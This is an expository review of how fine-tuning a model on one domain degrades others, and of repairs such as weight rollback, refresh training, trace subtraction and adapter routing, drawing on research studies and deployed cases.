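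In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model, on code, then maths, then question answering, then creative writing, with 5,120 examples per domain. Each stage continued from the best checkpoint of the previous one. The table gives the score in each domain after each stage.

| After training on | Code | Maths | Question answering | Writing |
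|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 29.57 | 43.19 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Maths | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 |

The model's maths score fell 8.8 points from its peak. It lost 6.6 of those points during training on question answering, which raised the question-answering score by only 1.8 points. The largest drop in any other domain was 2.2 points, in code. The final maths score was still 14.5 points above the untuned model's, so the loss appears only in comparison with the checkpoint that followed the maths stage.

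Training on question answering does not always harm maths performance. When Ding and colleagues trained the untuned model on question answering alone, its maths score rose from 43.19 to 55.31. The same data and recipe lowered the score by almost 7 points in a model that had just converged on maths. The slope term in the expansion probably explains the difference, since only the untuned model was still far from its best at maths.

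Order mattered too. When question answering came first and maths second, the question-answering score slipped only from 63.31 to 63.00.

### Small edits to shared neurons

Ding and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between the domains' gradients during a separate run that trained on all four domains at once. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For maths and question answering, it stayed close to zero throughout. Within single modules, some pairs of gradients conflicted consistently and others agreed, but the values were small.

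They then compared each single-domain expert with the untuned model. Between 77% and 89% of the weights had changed by less than one ten-millionth. In each layer, they listed the 10% of neurons that each domain had changed most, and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. The overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains. They call this weak, but two random lists would overlap by about 0.05, and two lists that overlap by 0.19 share about a third of their neurons.

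Ding and colleagues listed the 10% of neurons that were most active on each domain's inputs. The lists for maths and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, which means they shared about two thirds of their neurons. Training on question answering can therefore harm maths by changing a neuron that maths relies on, even if maths training hardly changed that neuron. Creative writing overlapped less with the other domains, at 0.263 to 0.296.

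Domains can also benefit from sharing neurons. In the neurons that both code and maths training changed heavily, the changes pointed in similar directions at every depth, which fits the 16 points that maths gained from code training. For maths and question answering, the changes conflicted in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. A team could have forecast either a gain or a loss from that pattern alone.

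Both measures also give the same number for a pair of domains regardless of which comes first. The harm was 6.6 points in one order and 0.3 in the other, so neither measure can predict its size without information about how sensitive each domain is at the time.

### Undoing part of an update

If a few neurons cause much of the harm, resetting them should restore maths performance and leave question answering almost intact. Ding and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying three quantities: how active it was in both domains, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how far that change opposed the earlier change from maths training. They then reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values before the question-answering stage, with no further training.

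| Units reset | Maths | Share of maths loss recovered | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.90 | 0% | 0 |
| 1.3%, at random | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| 1.3%, by score | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| 9.8%, by score, including attention units | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
| All | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

The larger rollback recovered more than half of the lost maths and kept over nine tenths of the gain in question answering. The evidence for the scoring rule itself is thinner. The comparison with random units covers only the smaller rollback, and each result comes from a single training run. Ranking neurons by activity alone, with the same number reset in each layer, also recovered 20.4%. Rankings by other single quantities recovered 13% to 17%.

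Choosing which weights to reset based only on how much they changed can also work. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 factual questions to be answered from memory. They made five versions, which differed in how reliably the untuned model could already answer the training questions. They then reset the weights that tuning had changed most to their original values. The table shows accuracy in the tuned domain.

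| How often the untuned model was right | No reset | 20% of weights reset | 40% reset | 60% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.4 | 58.3 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 25–50% | 58.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| 50–75% | 57.7 | 58.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 55.2 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Resetting 20% of the weights improved all five models by about 1 to 10 points, although it undid about 92% of the total change. On topics outside the tuning data, it improved four of the five. Resetting 40% still improved three models but severely degraded the other two.

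The collapse at 60% probably happens because nearly 99% of the change from fine-tuning is gone by then. The model is almost the untuned one, which may not give the short answers that the test accepts. If so, answering in the right form depended on tiny changes, and many of the largest changes did harm.

The proportion that can be safely reset also varies. With 240 training questions instead of 1,920, resetting 20% lowered the accuracy of one of the five models from 54.0% to 46.5%. Ye, Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing the proportion, so a team would have to test several.

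### Sensitive directions

Curvature could explain why a small part of an update does much of the harm. Ding and colleagues make the earlier expansion exact for steps of any size by averaging the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with more weight on the beginning of the line. Let δ be the question-answering update, g the slope of the maths loss before it and H̄ the averaged curvature. They split δ into the part v that the rollback undoes and the part r that it keeps:

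harm to maths = gᵀδ + ½vᵀH̄v + vᵀH̄r + ½rᵀH̄r

The term vᵀH̄r involves both parts, so in general nobody can work out the harm done by v without knowing r.

The study measured the curvature at single checkpoints, rather than H̄, by nudging the weights slightly forwards and backwards along v and recording how the maths gradient changed. At the checkpoint just after the maths stage, the curvature along v was 4.5 times that of a random selection with the same number of units in each layer, and 7.4 times that of a random selection made without regard to layer. The rollback had therefore picked out weights to which maths was unusually sensitive.

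The maths loss did not stay bowl-shaped along v through the question-answering stage. After 150 steps, the curvature along v was only 1.3 to 2.2 times that of the random selections. By the end of the stage it was negative, so the loss curved downwards along v. The curvature estimate also halved in size when the researchers used a smaller nudge, although the ratios stayed at about 4 and 5.

The curvature also does not give the size of the harm in useful units. For the first checkpoint, the term ½vᵀHv is about 0.0001 in the GRPO training loss, and there is no known way to convert this into the 3.8 points in maths that undoing v recovered.

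### Refreshing the lost domain

A refresh is a further round of training on the domain that got worse. Curvature may explain why it can work quickly. In the earlier example, the maths loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along the other. If an update moves both weights by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.505 above its minimum. With a learning rate of 0.005, each step of gradient descent halves the error in the steep direction but shrinks the error in the flat one by only 0.5%. After five steps, the loss is 0.005 above its minimum, so 99% of the harm is gone. The flat weight has moved only 2.5% of the way back, so whatever training on the later domain stored there is almost unchanged.

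Ding and colleagues prove a bound along these lines for plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, but they train with GRPO, whose objective changes as the model does. In practice, a maths refresh at the end of the sequence worked well.

| Model | Code | Maths | Question answering | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the sequence | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| After a maths refresh | 51.05 | 66.04 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |
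| After a refresh on all four domains | 51.09 | 63.54 | 62.56 | 86.08 | 65.82 |
| Joint training from the start | 48.61 | 64.80 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |
| Single-domain experts | 52.67 | 66.84 | 63.31 | 86.24 | 67.27 |

The refresh brought the maths score to within a point of the maths expert's and lowered the writing score by about half a point. Differences that small could be due to chance. The refresh on all four domains recovered less of the maths score but did slightly better in the other three.

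The refresh took 135 training steps, far fewer than the 525 needed to train the maths expert from the untuned model but not far below the 180 of the original maths stage. Most of the recovery came early in the refresh. In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a 45-step refresh also restored maths, but training on question answering had lowered the maths score by only 0.6 points, too little to test the method.

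Refreshing one domain is itself fine-tuning and can harm others. When Ding and colleagues refreshed code after the maths stage, the first steps improved code and did little harm, but longer training visibly lowered maths performance.

A refresh may also be quick because the ability was never lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output. But they could still recognise those rules in a prompt and predict what should follow, and this ability faded only after much longer training.

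*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can forget a feature. The model may give the feature less room in its activations, or its later layers may stop reading the feature correctly. In the second case, a small correction might be enough to fix the problem. Ding and colleagues did not test which of these happened to maths.

*HyperRepair* (2026) proposes an alternative to rollback and refresh that freezes the tuned weights and adds a separate path to correct the model's general abilities. A gate can switch this path off, which restores the tuned model's original answers.

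### How an ability survives later training

The damage may also depend on how the model learned the ability. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 19,000 maths problems, one by SFT on a larger model's solutions and the other by GRPO on its own attempts. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the SFT copy scored 81.6% and the GRPO copy 85.4%.

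The researchers then gave each copy ten steps of SFT on other data and measured retention, the share of its maths accuracy that remained. They call this procedure RETENTION PROBE. They averaged retention over MATH500 and two AIME competition exams of 30 problems each.

| Later training data | Retention, SFT | Retention, GRPO | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions | 49.98% | 49.68% | −0.3 (−7.5 to 6.2) |
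| Wrong code solutions | 78.03% | 84.29% | +6.3 (−5.0 to 15.4) |
| News summaries | 72.58% | 95.02% | +22.4 (13.1 to 31.8) |

Maths learned through GRPO survived later training on summaries much better than maths learned through SFT, but the two survived equally badly when the later data was maths. That data consisted of incorrect solutions from a much smaller model, so the result shows how fast bad maths can damage a model. Ordinary further training on maths would probably do far less damage. Errors in code data seem to matter little, since retention with correct solutions was 68.5% for SFT and 83.1% for GRPO.

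The gap on summaries comes mostly from the two small exams. On MATH500, the SFT model kept 97% of its accuracy and the GRPO model kept 99%. On the 2024 AIME, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 24.0% to 14.8%, while the GRPO model's did not change. The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs.

The pattern also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, another open model, but was weaker in Qwen3-8B. GRPO's advantage was 10.5 points after summaries and 6.0 after wrong maths, a difference that could be chance.

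GRPO's advantage may come largely from the data the model trained on. Jiang, Peng and colleagues also used SFT to train a copy on correct solutions written by the GRPO model. After later training on summaries, this copy retained 92.05% of its maths performance, close to the GRPO model's 95.02%. But it often failed to stop writing. Even before the summary training, 31.5% of its answers on MATH500 ran to the length limit, compared with 3% for the GRPO model.

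*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares SFT and reinforcement learning as a model learns a new task, answering science questions. The model learned faster with SFT, but SFT did more damage to the attention heads that its earlier abilities depended on. The amount of drift in the model's outputs did not fully predict how much it forgot.

### Compressible yet fragile

Jiang, Peng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They applied singular value decomposition to the changes in 252 weight matrices in each model. This method splits any change to a matrix into simple parts, each of which adds one output pattern in response to one input pattern, and ranks them by size. The researchers then kept only the largest parts, or removed only those, and measured how much of the gain in maths was left.

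| Change to the update | Gain left, GRPO | Gain left, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the 8 largest parts of each matrix | 83.1% | 27.4% |
| Remove only the largest part | 81.0% | 94.6% |
| Remove the 32 largest parts | 54.8% | 78.8% |

One paper calls the GRPO update "compressible yet fragile". Eight parts per matrix hold most of what the model learned, but removing the largest part loses 19% of the model's gain, compared with 5% for the SFT model. A possible explanation is that training on summaries leaves GRPO's few important directions alone, while training on wrong maths disturbs them.

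The researchers did not measure how far the later training moved the model along those directions, so this remains a conjecture. The contrast also depends on how they measure the portion of each update they keep. The eight largest parts make up 18.5% of the squared length of GRPO's update, but 3.5% of SFT's. When they kept a quarter of the squared length of each update, the SFT model retained more of its original gain (106%) than the GRPO model (88%).

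SFT's update to these matrices was also about 19 times as long as GRPO's, and SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high.

### Updates at right angles

The SFT and GRPO updates taught nearly the same skill but were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.003. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compares updates for different domains using tuning vectors, which are the tuned weights minus the untuned ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, the vector for medicine was also at right angles to those for maths and code, which were slightly similar to each other. The vector for general instruction following overlapped a little with the others, which suggests some common content, as did the shared component in GAIN's scaling factors.

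In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so finding two updates at right angles is weak evidence that they don't interfere. The domains did interfere in practice. The Qwen maths model scored about 80% lower than the medical one on a medical benchmark, and the medical model scored about 23% lower than the maths one on maths. Tanwar and colleagues then added both update vectors to the untuned model. The combined model did far better than the maths model at medicine, but it beat the medical model on only three of nine maths benchmarks.

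They also measured what a tuning vector contributes by subtracting it from each of three tuned medical models and recording the change in their average accuracy on ten medical tests.

| Medical model | Tuned | Vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-Alpha | 72.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta | 80.2 | 74.4 |
| MediPhi | 79.3 | 78.9 |

Subtracting the whole vector gives back the untuned model, so this compares each model before and after tuning. Much of the difference may have little to do with medicine. The untuned Llama never put its reasoning between the required markers, while the tuned one did so 89% of the time. MediPhi started from a model that already followed instructions, and it lost almost nothing when the vector was subtracted.

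### A habit that does not depend on the input

Running the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs can show more than comparing their weights. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.550 on MMStar, a general test of this ability. A version fine-tuned on biomedical images scored 0.347, while versions fine-tuned on food and satellite images scored 0.525 and 0.542.

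The researchers passed the same inputs through the tuned and untuned models, subtracted one set of hidden states (the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer) from the other, and averaged the differences to get what they call a trace. The trace was about as strong with a blank image (0.285) as with the right one (0.265), so the tuned model had acquired a constant push towards answers typical of its domain. The tuned model also relied less on images, since replacing the image with a wrong or blank one on general questions hurt it less than it hurt the untuned model.

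Subtracting 0.6 times the trace while the biomedical model ran gave the best result, raising its MMStar score from 0.347 to 0.457 and recovering 54% of the loss. Subtracting the full trace lowered the score to 0.248, and subtracting 1.2 times the trace lowered it to 0.030. Traces from the wrong domains made the model worse. Random directions gave an average of at most 0.386, though one of them reached 0.467.

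The method recovered 46% of the loss in a second family of models, LLaVA-NeXT, but only 2% in Llama-3.2-Vision. Zeng and colleagues think this is because Llama feeds images into the language model differently.

The trace appeared early in training. In a biomedical run of 10,000 steps, the loss of attention to images was almost complete after about 1,000 steps, though the trace kept growing. A team could therefore catch this kind of harm by testing an early checkpoint, before completing the full run.

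Zeng and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the average hidden state close to the untuned model's during training. It shrank the trace from 25.8 to 0.7 and improved predictions on general examples. On MMStar, the penalised model scored 0.560. Plain tuning in the same experiment scored 0.555, the same as the untuned model, so there was no loss on that test for the penalty to prevent.

### What the measurements predict in advance

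Zeng and colleagues built on earlier work that used hidden-state differences to recover information about the tuning data in text-only models. These traces can show what a model was trained on, but not necessarily how much the tuning harmed it. Their paper links the largest trace to the largest loss, yet its own figures show the opposite. The food model had the strongest trace (0.586) and lost 0.025 on MMStar, while the biomedical model had the weakest peak (0.452) and lost 0.203.

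| Measurement | When a team can have it | How it did as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of whole-model gradients | Before tuning | Near zero for maths and question answering |
| Overlap of active neurons | Before tuning | Highest for the pair with the worst harm, but the same in either order |
| Direction of edits on shared neurons | After tuning on both domains | Mixed for maths and question answering |
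| Curvature along the update | After tuning | High at first, then negative |
| Strength of the hidden-state trace | From early in tuning | Lowest for the model with the largest loss |

The overlap of active neurons is the most promising predictor, since it needs only a model and some sample inputs from each domain. But the evidence for it is one badly damaged pair of domains out of six, all in one model, and that pair gained 12 points when training began from the untuned model. The sparse-autoencoder forecast described earlier also works before tuning, though it predicts only the size of a change and not its direction. A proper test would record forecasts for many pairs of domains before any training and then compare them with the scores, which none of these studies did.

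The repairs also depend on test scores. The researchers chose the 20% reset, the dose of 0.6 and the length of the maths refresh by trying several values and scoring the results. Without test questions for a domain, a team would not know that the model had got worse in it, or when a repair had gone too far.

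## Reports from systems in use

The researchers in the studies above tested other domains, but an organisation that tunes a model for its own work may test only the domain it wants to improve, and it can't repair losses it hasn't noticed. Published cases describe what happens then, how people found the harm and what it took to repair it. They can't show how common the harm is, because organisations choose what to publish and few would publish a failed tuning run. Live systems also change in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a worse result to any one change.

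### Tickets and documents at a Romanian agency

The clearest case comes from AFIR, the Romanian agency that administers EU funds for rural development. In *RAGAL*, Mușetoiu (2026) describes an assistant for the agency's technical-support staff. It searches past support tickets and internal documents for relevant passages, and a language model drafts an answer from them. The data is not allowed to leave the building, so Mușetoiu did all the training on one laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory.

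The search uses one embedding model, bge-m3, for both domains. The model turns each text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. The index contains 24,099 passages from tickets and 815 from documents such as procedures and manuals.

Mușetoiu fine-tuned the model on 4,835 pairs, each a user's description of a problem and the ticket's resolution. On 300 other tickets, recall@10, the share of searches with the right passage among the first ten results, rose from 0.663 to 0.850. The ticket scores and training curves came from ticket data alone, so they could not have shown a problem, and everyday use did not suggest one. The drop in performance on documents appeared only when Mușetoiu built a separate test of 126 questions about them.

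| Model | Tickets, recall@1 | Tickets, recall@10 | Documents, recall@1 | Documents, recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.397 | 0.663 | 0.484 | 0.881 |
| Tuned on tickets | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.421 | 0.849 |
| Tuned on tickets and documents | 0.583 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.881 |

To fix the drop on documents, Mușetoiu had a language model on the same laptop write three questions about each document passage, which took a little over two hours. Removing duplicates and setting aside the test questions left 1,962 new training pairs. Another 72 minutes of training on tickets and documents together brought the document score back to 0.881 and kept the gain on tickets. Mușetoiu advises building a test set for every domain before tuning a shared model, because "the damage is silent".

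The advice is sound, but the measured damage was small. The fall from 0.881 to 0.849 is four questions out of 126, and recall@1 fell by eight questions. All five published measures fell, but they come from the same 126 searches and Mușetoiu gives no confidence intervals, so chance could explain some of the loss.

The test questions are also synthetic. This matters little for the measured loss, since neither the original model nor the ticket-tuned one had trained on such questions. But the final model had trained on questions from the same generator, so its document scores are probably too high compared with the original's, which would overstate the repair. Mușetoiu, however, considers comparisons between models on this set valid and warns only about the absolute scores.

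In another fault in the same system, the serving software cut off the beginning of every long prompt for weeks, including the assistant's instructions and the best search results. Mușetoiu had blamed the resulting errors on the small language model, and discovered the truncation only after replaying two real support requests.

### Separate tests from the start

Some teams prepare a test for each domain before they tune. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN whose documentation is spread across wikis, websites and a help forum. The team tuned one embedding model per source on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from each of three sources, and another on all 12,000 pairs. The team set aside 1,000 test questions from each source to check whether tuning on one source harmed search in the others. The assistant uses a model tuned on pairs from all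 the sources.

Tuning on one ATLAS source might even help with the others, because they share jargon. Words such as "track" and "trigger" have special meanings at ATLAS that a general model may not know, and it could learn them from any of the three sources. At AFIR, users describe their problems in colloquial Romanian, while the documents are in formal prose. The original model already found the right document in 88% of searches, which left less to gain.

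T-Tech, which has more than 200 internal applications, tested each ability separately and caught a larger loss before release. Tsymboi and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model on several abilities at once. Training on instruction following and function calling together raised the instruction score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the English function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. When they added a reward for general answers, the function-calling score recovered, but the instruction score fell to 0.687, below its starting point. They therefore trained three expert models separately and merged their weights.

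### Averages in live tests

Recommendation services often use A/B tests to compare an updated model with the current one on live traffic. They usually report an average over markets or pages.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-train and Fine-tune*, describe a recommender on the homepage of a large food-delivery platform. They froze a shared model of about a billion parameters and trained a small added module for each of 11 domains (two page types, three mealtimes and six regions). They scored each domain by AUC, the chance that the model ranks an item the user clicked above one the user ignored. AUC rose in ten domains and fell in one, the second page type, from 0.730 to 0.726, though the average for the two page types still rose.

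A month-long live test on both page types, with 8% of users, raised orders by 0.61% and the platform's measure of net profit by 0.74%. Both figures combine the two page types, so they don't show whether clicks fell on the second. The platform then released the modules for page types on its homepage. This may have been right even for the second page type, since the model predicted purchases there better. But because the shared model was frozen, the platform could also have kept using it unchanged to predict clicks on that page.

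*Cross-Country Code-Mixing for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a shopping platform in six countries. Simpler ways of sharing data between countries improved recommendations in some and made them worse in others. The final method had the best offline scores in all six. In a live test on 10% of traffic over 11 days, advertising revenue rose by 1.77% and orders by 2.64%, but these figures combine all six countries.

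Results from live systems can also suggest that joint training hurt performance without proving it. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes a model trained on three kinds of advertising space and then tuned on search ads alone. The tuning raised the improvement in click prediction on search ads from 7.5% to 8.5%. The researchers suspect that the three kinds of ad had interfered with each other. But more training on search ads might have helped even without interference, and only a comparison with a model trained on search ads from the start could show which explanation is right.

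A large live test can at least show whether tuning helped overall. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tuned Google's Gemini on the company's internal code and documents and compared it with the standard model in a blind test with 29,000 developers. The tuned model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and about 17% more of its code survived. Both figures are averages over all kinds of programming work.

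### Translations that look fine on average

Testing each domain separately is not enough if the metric doesn't detect the harm. Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, studied this at RWS Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. They tuned two general translation models on eight domains in total, including law, medicine and film subtitles. They used public data and deliberately trained long enough to cause forgetting, so the losses are larger than a careful team would accept.

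Translation quality on general news text fell after tuning on any of the eight domains. The drop in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 2.0 points after tuning on articles about Kyoto to 22.3 after tuning on the Koran. Saunders and DeNeefe also counted word-level negative flips, meaning words that the general model had translated correctly and the tuned model no longer did. This count did not correlate significantly with the drop in BLEU or in COMET, another standard score. As with the tweet taggers, gains on some words can offset losses on others in an overall score.

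Losing some of these words changed the meaning. The model tuned on medical text wrote "million" where the general model had correctly written "billion". The medical text contained "million" 464 times and never contained "billion". Similarly, the model tuned on the Koran replaced "week" with "month". The models lost words missing from the tuning data most often, dropping 11% to 65% of their occurrences depending on the domain, compared with 7% to 17% for words that were in the data. Adding a small set of general sentences, chosen to cover the missing vocabulary, prevented much of the forgetting.

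### Retraining with a limit on regressions

A team that retrains a model repeatedly can't inspect every word, so it needs a rule for accepting updates. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small models from logs of their use. A large language model runs the whole process. It sorts the logged answers into right and wrong, groups the errors by cause, and tests the deployed model on new inputs to check that each weakness is real. It then builds a training set from corrected errors, similar inputs with different answers, and a little replay data. Each round starts from the base model, so undoing an update only means going back to the previous training set.

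To pass, a new model must by default score at least 96% on the logged errors and get at most two answers wrong in a sample that the deployed model got right. Because the test set changes as new errors appear, the new model must also stay within the limit of two on the previous checkpoint's test set. The limit is a fixed count, so a larger test set doesn't allow more regressions.

Performance can still decline from one round to the next under this rule, although Atreja and colleagues conclude that it never does. Two regressions per round can add up over many rounds, since the system rechecks only the previous test set. Both can also fall in the same small domain, and a domain missing from the sample has no protection.

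A test of the system used a classifier that sorts requests into 30 intents. The classifier had labelled 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly, or 84.9%. After retraining on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of the 453 earlier errors right and made one new error on a sample of 198 requests it had previously got right. The system then added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors. Accuracy on the earlier errors fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system restored the previous version of the classifier.

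The paper's summary describes this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is accuracy on all requests and the second is the share of old errors fixed. The training set also included corrected versions of the test errors, so the 99.3% partly reflects memorization. The requests came from a public benchmark that the company ran through its platform, not from customers.

In seven further scenarios, the researchers simulated three rounds of logs, with more misleading examples in each round. They compared the system with naive retraining, which uses the logs without filtering them. In six of the seven scenarios, the naively retrained model ended 0.9 to 6.9 points below where it started. The paper's claim that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points" refers to the gap between the two methods on TriviaQA, a trivia question set. There the naive model fell only from 34.0% to 33.1%,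 and 39.5 points of the gap existed before any misleading data arrived. The system's own scores could not fall, because it keeps the old model whenever the new one does worse.

A more controlled test on school mathematics gave every method correct answers to train on. The system scored 72.2%, compared with 71.2% for training on only the clean data and 64.4% for training on all the data. Filtering out misleading examples clearly helped. The system's lead over training on clean data is about six questions out of 572, which could be due to chance.

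### Driving planners after seven updates

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, built a benchmark that imitates updates to a deployed self-driving system's planner, the part that chooses the car's path. They tuned two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group after another, with four methods. One of these, gradient projection, removes the part of an update that would disturb what earlier groups use.

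The table gives the main runs' scores, from 0 to 1, in simulated driving. The test had 56 scenarios, eight from each group.

| Method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Starting planner | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Tuning all weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Five of the eight changes are statistically clear losses. The other three, including the two tiny gains, could be chance. All eight final planners then scored below their starting points in a test on 630 scenarios. Diffusion Planner fell from 0.851 to 0.820 with replay and to 0.829 with projection.

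With 56 scenarios, the smaller test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so it would usually miss a loss of 0.05. Detecting a loss of that size reliably takes about 90 scenarios per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner. The larger test had 90 per group, which by the same calculation is enough to reliably detect changes of about 0.04 in Diffusion Planner. But the losses with replay and projection were only 0.031 and 0.022, and Li and colleagues give no intervals for them, so those two planners may have got slightly worse or stayed the same.

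Two common measurements would have missed the clear losses. One compares the planned path with the path a human driver took, without simulating what happens next. By that measure, PlanTF improved in 6 of 12 runs, though its simulated driving got worse in all 12. The other is the usual measure of forgetting, which compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group. The damage was already there when PlanTF had just learned each group, so the average change over the 12 runs was only −0.007 by this measure, compared with a drop of 0.135 from the starting planner.

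Most of Diffusion Planner's drop in score with plain adapters came from one of the seven training groups, labelled "stationary". When the model trained on that group last, its score fell to 0.318. When it trained on that group first, later updates reversed most of the drop and the final score was 0.776. Training on all seven groups together gave 0.822, almost exactly the starting score.

These figures reflect the training recipe more than how cars behave on the road. Li and colleagues used recorded data and no vehicle fleet, and trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves. Every update ran for 20 passes through its data without early stopping. A team protecting a working planner would probably use early stopping.

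Companies also have too few test cases in their own domains. *Wnuan* (2026) reports results by business area for a model that answers questions about one company's internal knowledge. Six differences between successive versions of the model were significant when tested individually, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a controlled comparison of training data, a version trained on the model's remaining errors scored 89.4% overall, against 86.3% for one trained on everything. The version trained on errors scored lower in production technology and sales, but no difference in any single area was significant, so the company can't tell whether those two declines are real.

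## Guarantees built into the model or its training

Expert isolation and the other training recipes described earlier don't rule out damage in any single domain, and tests can miss it. Some researchers therefore try to build the protection into the model or its training. The guarantees they offer differ a great deal:

| Approach | Guarantee | Baseline | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a router | Old answers for requests that reach the general model | General model | The router sends them there |
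| Written guidance in the prompt | Deleting the text restores the old behaviour | Model without the text | None, but scores can fall while the text is in use |
| Trainable part beside frozen features | Error of no higher order than either baseline, in the tuned domain only | Training from scratch, or a linear layer on the frozen features | A smooth target and ideal training |
| Certified region of weights | An old domain's average accuracy stays above a threshold | The threshold | Every update stays inside the region |
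| Limit on worsened examples | At most a set share of stored examples get worse by more than a tolerance | Model before tuning | Exact gradients |

### Freezing the model and routing requests

An organisation can keep the general model's weights unchanged, train a separate adapter for each domain it wants to improve, and use a router to send each request to an adapter or the unchanged model. Requests sent to the unchanged model get the same answers as before, however badly the adapters turned out, so the protection depends on the router's choices.

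Take one domain. Let g be the gain in accuracy from the right adapter, l the loss from a wrong one, both relative to the general model, and m the share of the domain's requests that go to a wrong adapter. Then

net gain = (1 − m)g − ml

which is positive only if m is below g/(g + l). The table uses invented gains and a loss of 20 points for each wrong choice.

| Domain | Gain g | m = 2% | m = 5% | m = 10% | Break-even m |
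|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 | +7.4 | +6.6 | +5.2 | 28.6% |
| Law | 2 | +1.6 | +0.9 | −0.2 | 9.1% |
| Support tickets (no adapter) | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0% |

A domain with no adapter can't gain from routing, so every misrouted request makes its results worse. If the router mistakenly chooses the general model instead of a wrong adapter, l is zero and the domain only misses part of its gain. A router that uses the general model when uncertain is therefore much safer than one that always picks an adapter.

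Using the wrong adapter does cause losses of this kind. *KALAVAI* found them in every mismatched pair it tested, and *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports that adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medical questions often performed worse than the base model on each other's domains.

Shekar and Krishnan (2025), in *Adaptive Minds*, had a general model choose among 30 adapters after reading a short description of each. It chose well for 59 of 60 hand-picked requests, or 98.3%, though with so few requests the true error rate could be as high as 9%. In a separate study, they measured what routing did to accuracy (in per cent):

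| Test | General model | Matching adapter | Routed system | Sent to the matching adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 12.3 | 41.7 | 39.7 | 100% |
| Graph-database queries | 0.0 | 39.3 | 38.0 | 92% |
| Removing personal data | 2.7 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 99% |
| Quantum programming | 10.6 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 93% |

The routed system kept most of the gain, but these tests limit how much misrouting can hurt. A wrong adapter can't push accuracy below zero, so l can't exceed the general model's own score, which here is at most 12.3. Misrouting can do more harm where the general model is already good. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the general model scored 86.0% and the matching adapter 88.0%, a gain of 2 points. Misrouting 9% of requests would cancel almost all of that gain if accuracy on those requests fell 20 points below the general model's.

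One of Shekar and Krishnan's results is far below the base model's, although they write that "the floor is the base model itself". On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that none of their adapters had trained on, routing lowered accuracy by 20.7 points. The adapters' answers were not in the format that the scoring program required. When the general model consulted the adapters but wrote the final answer itself, accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

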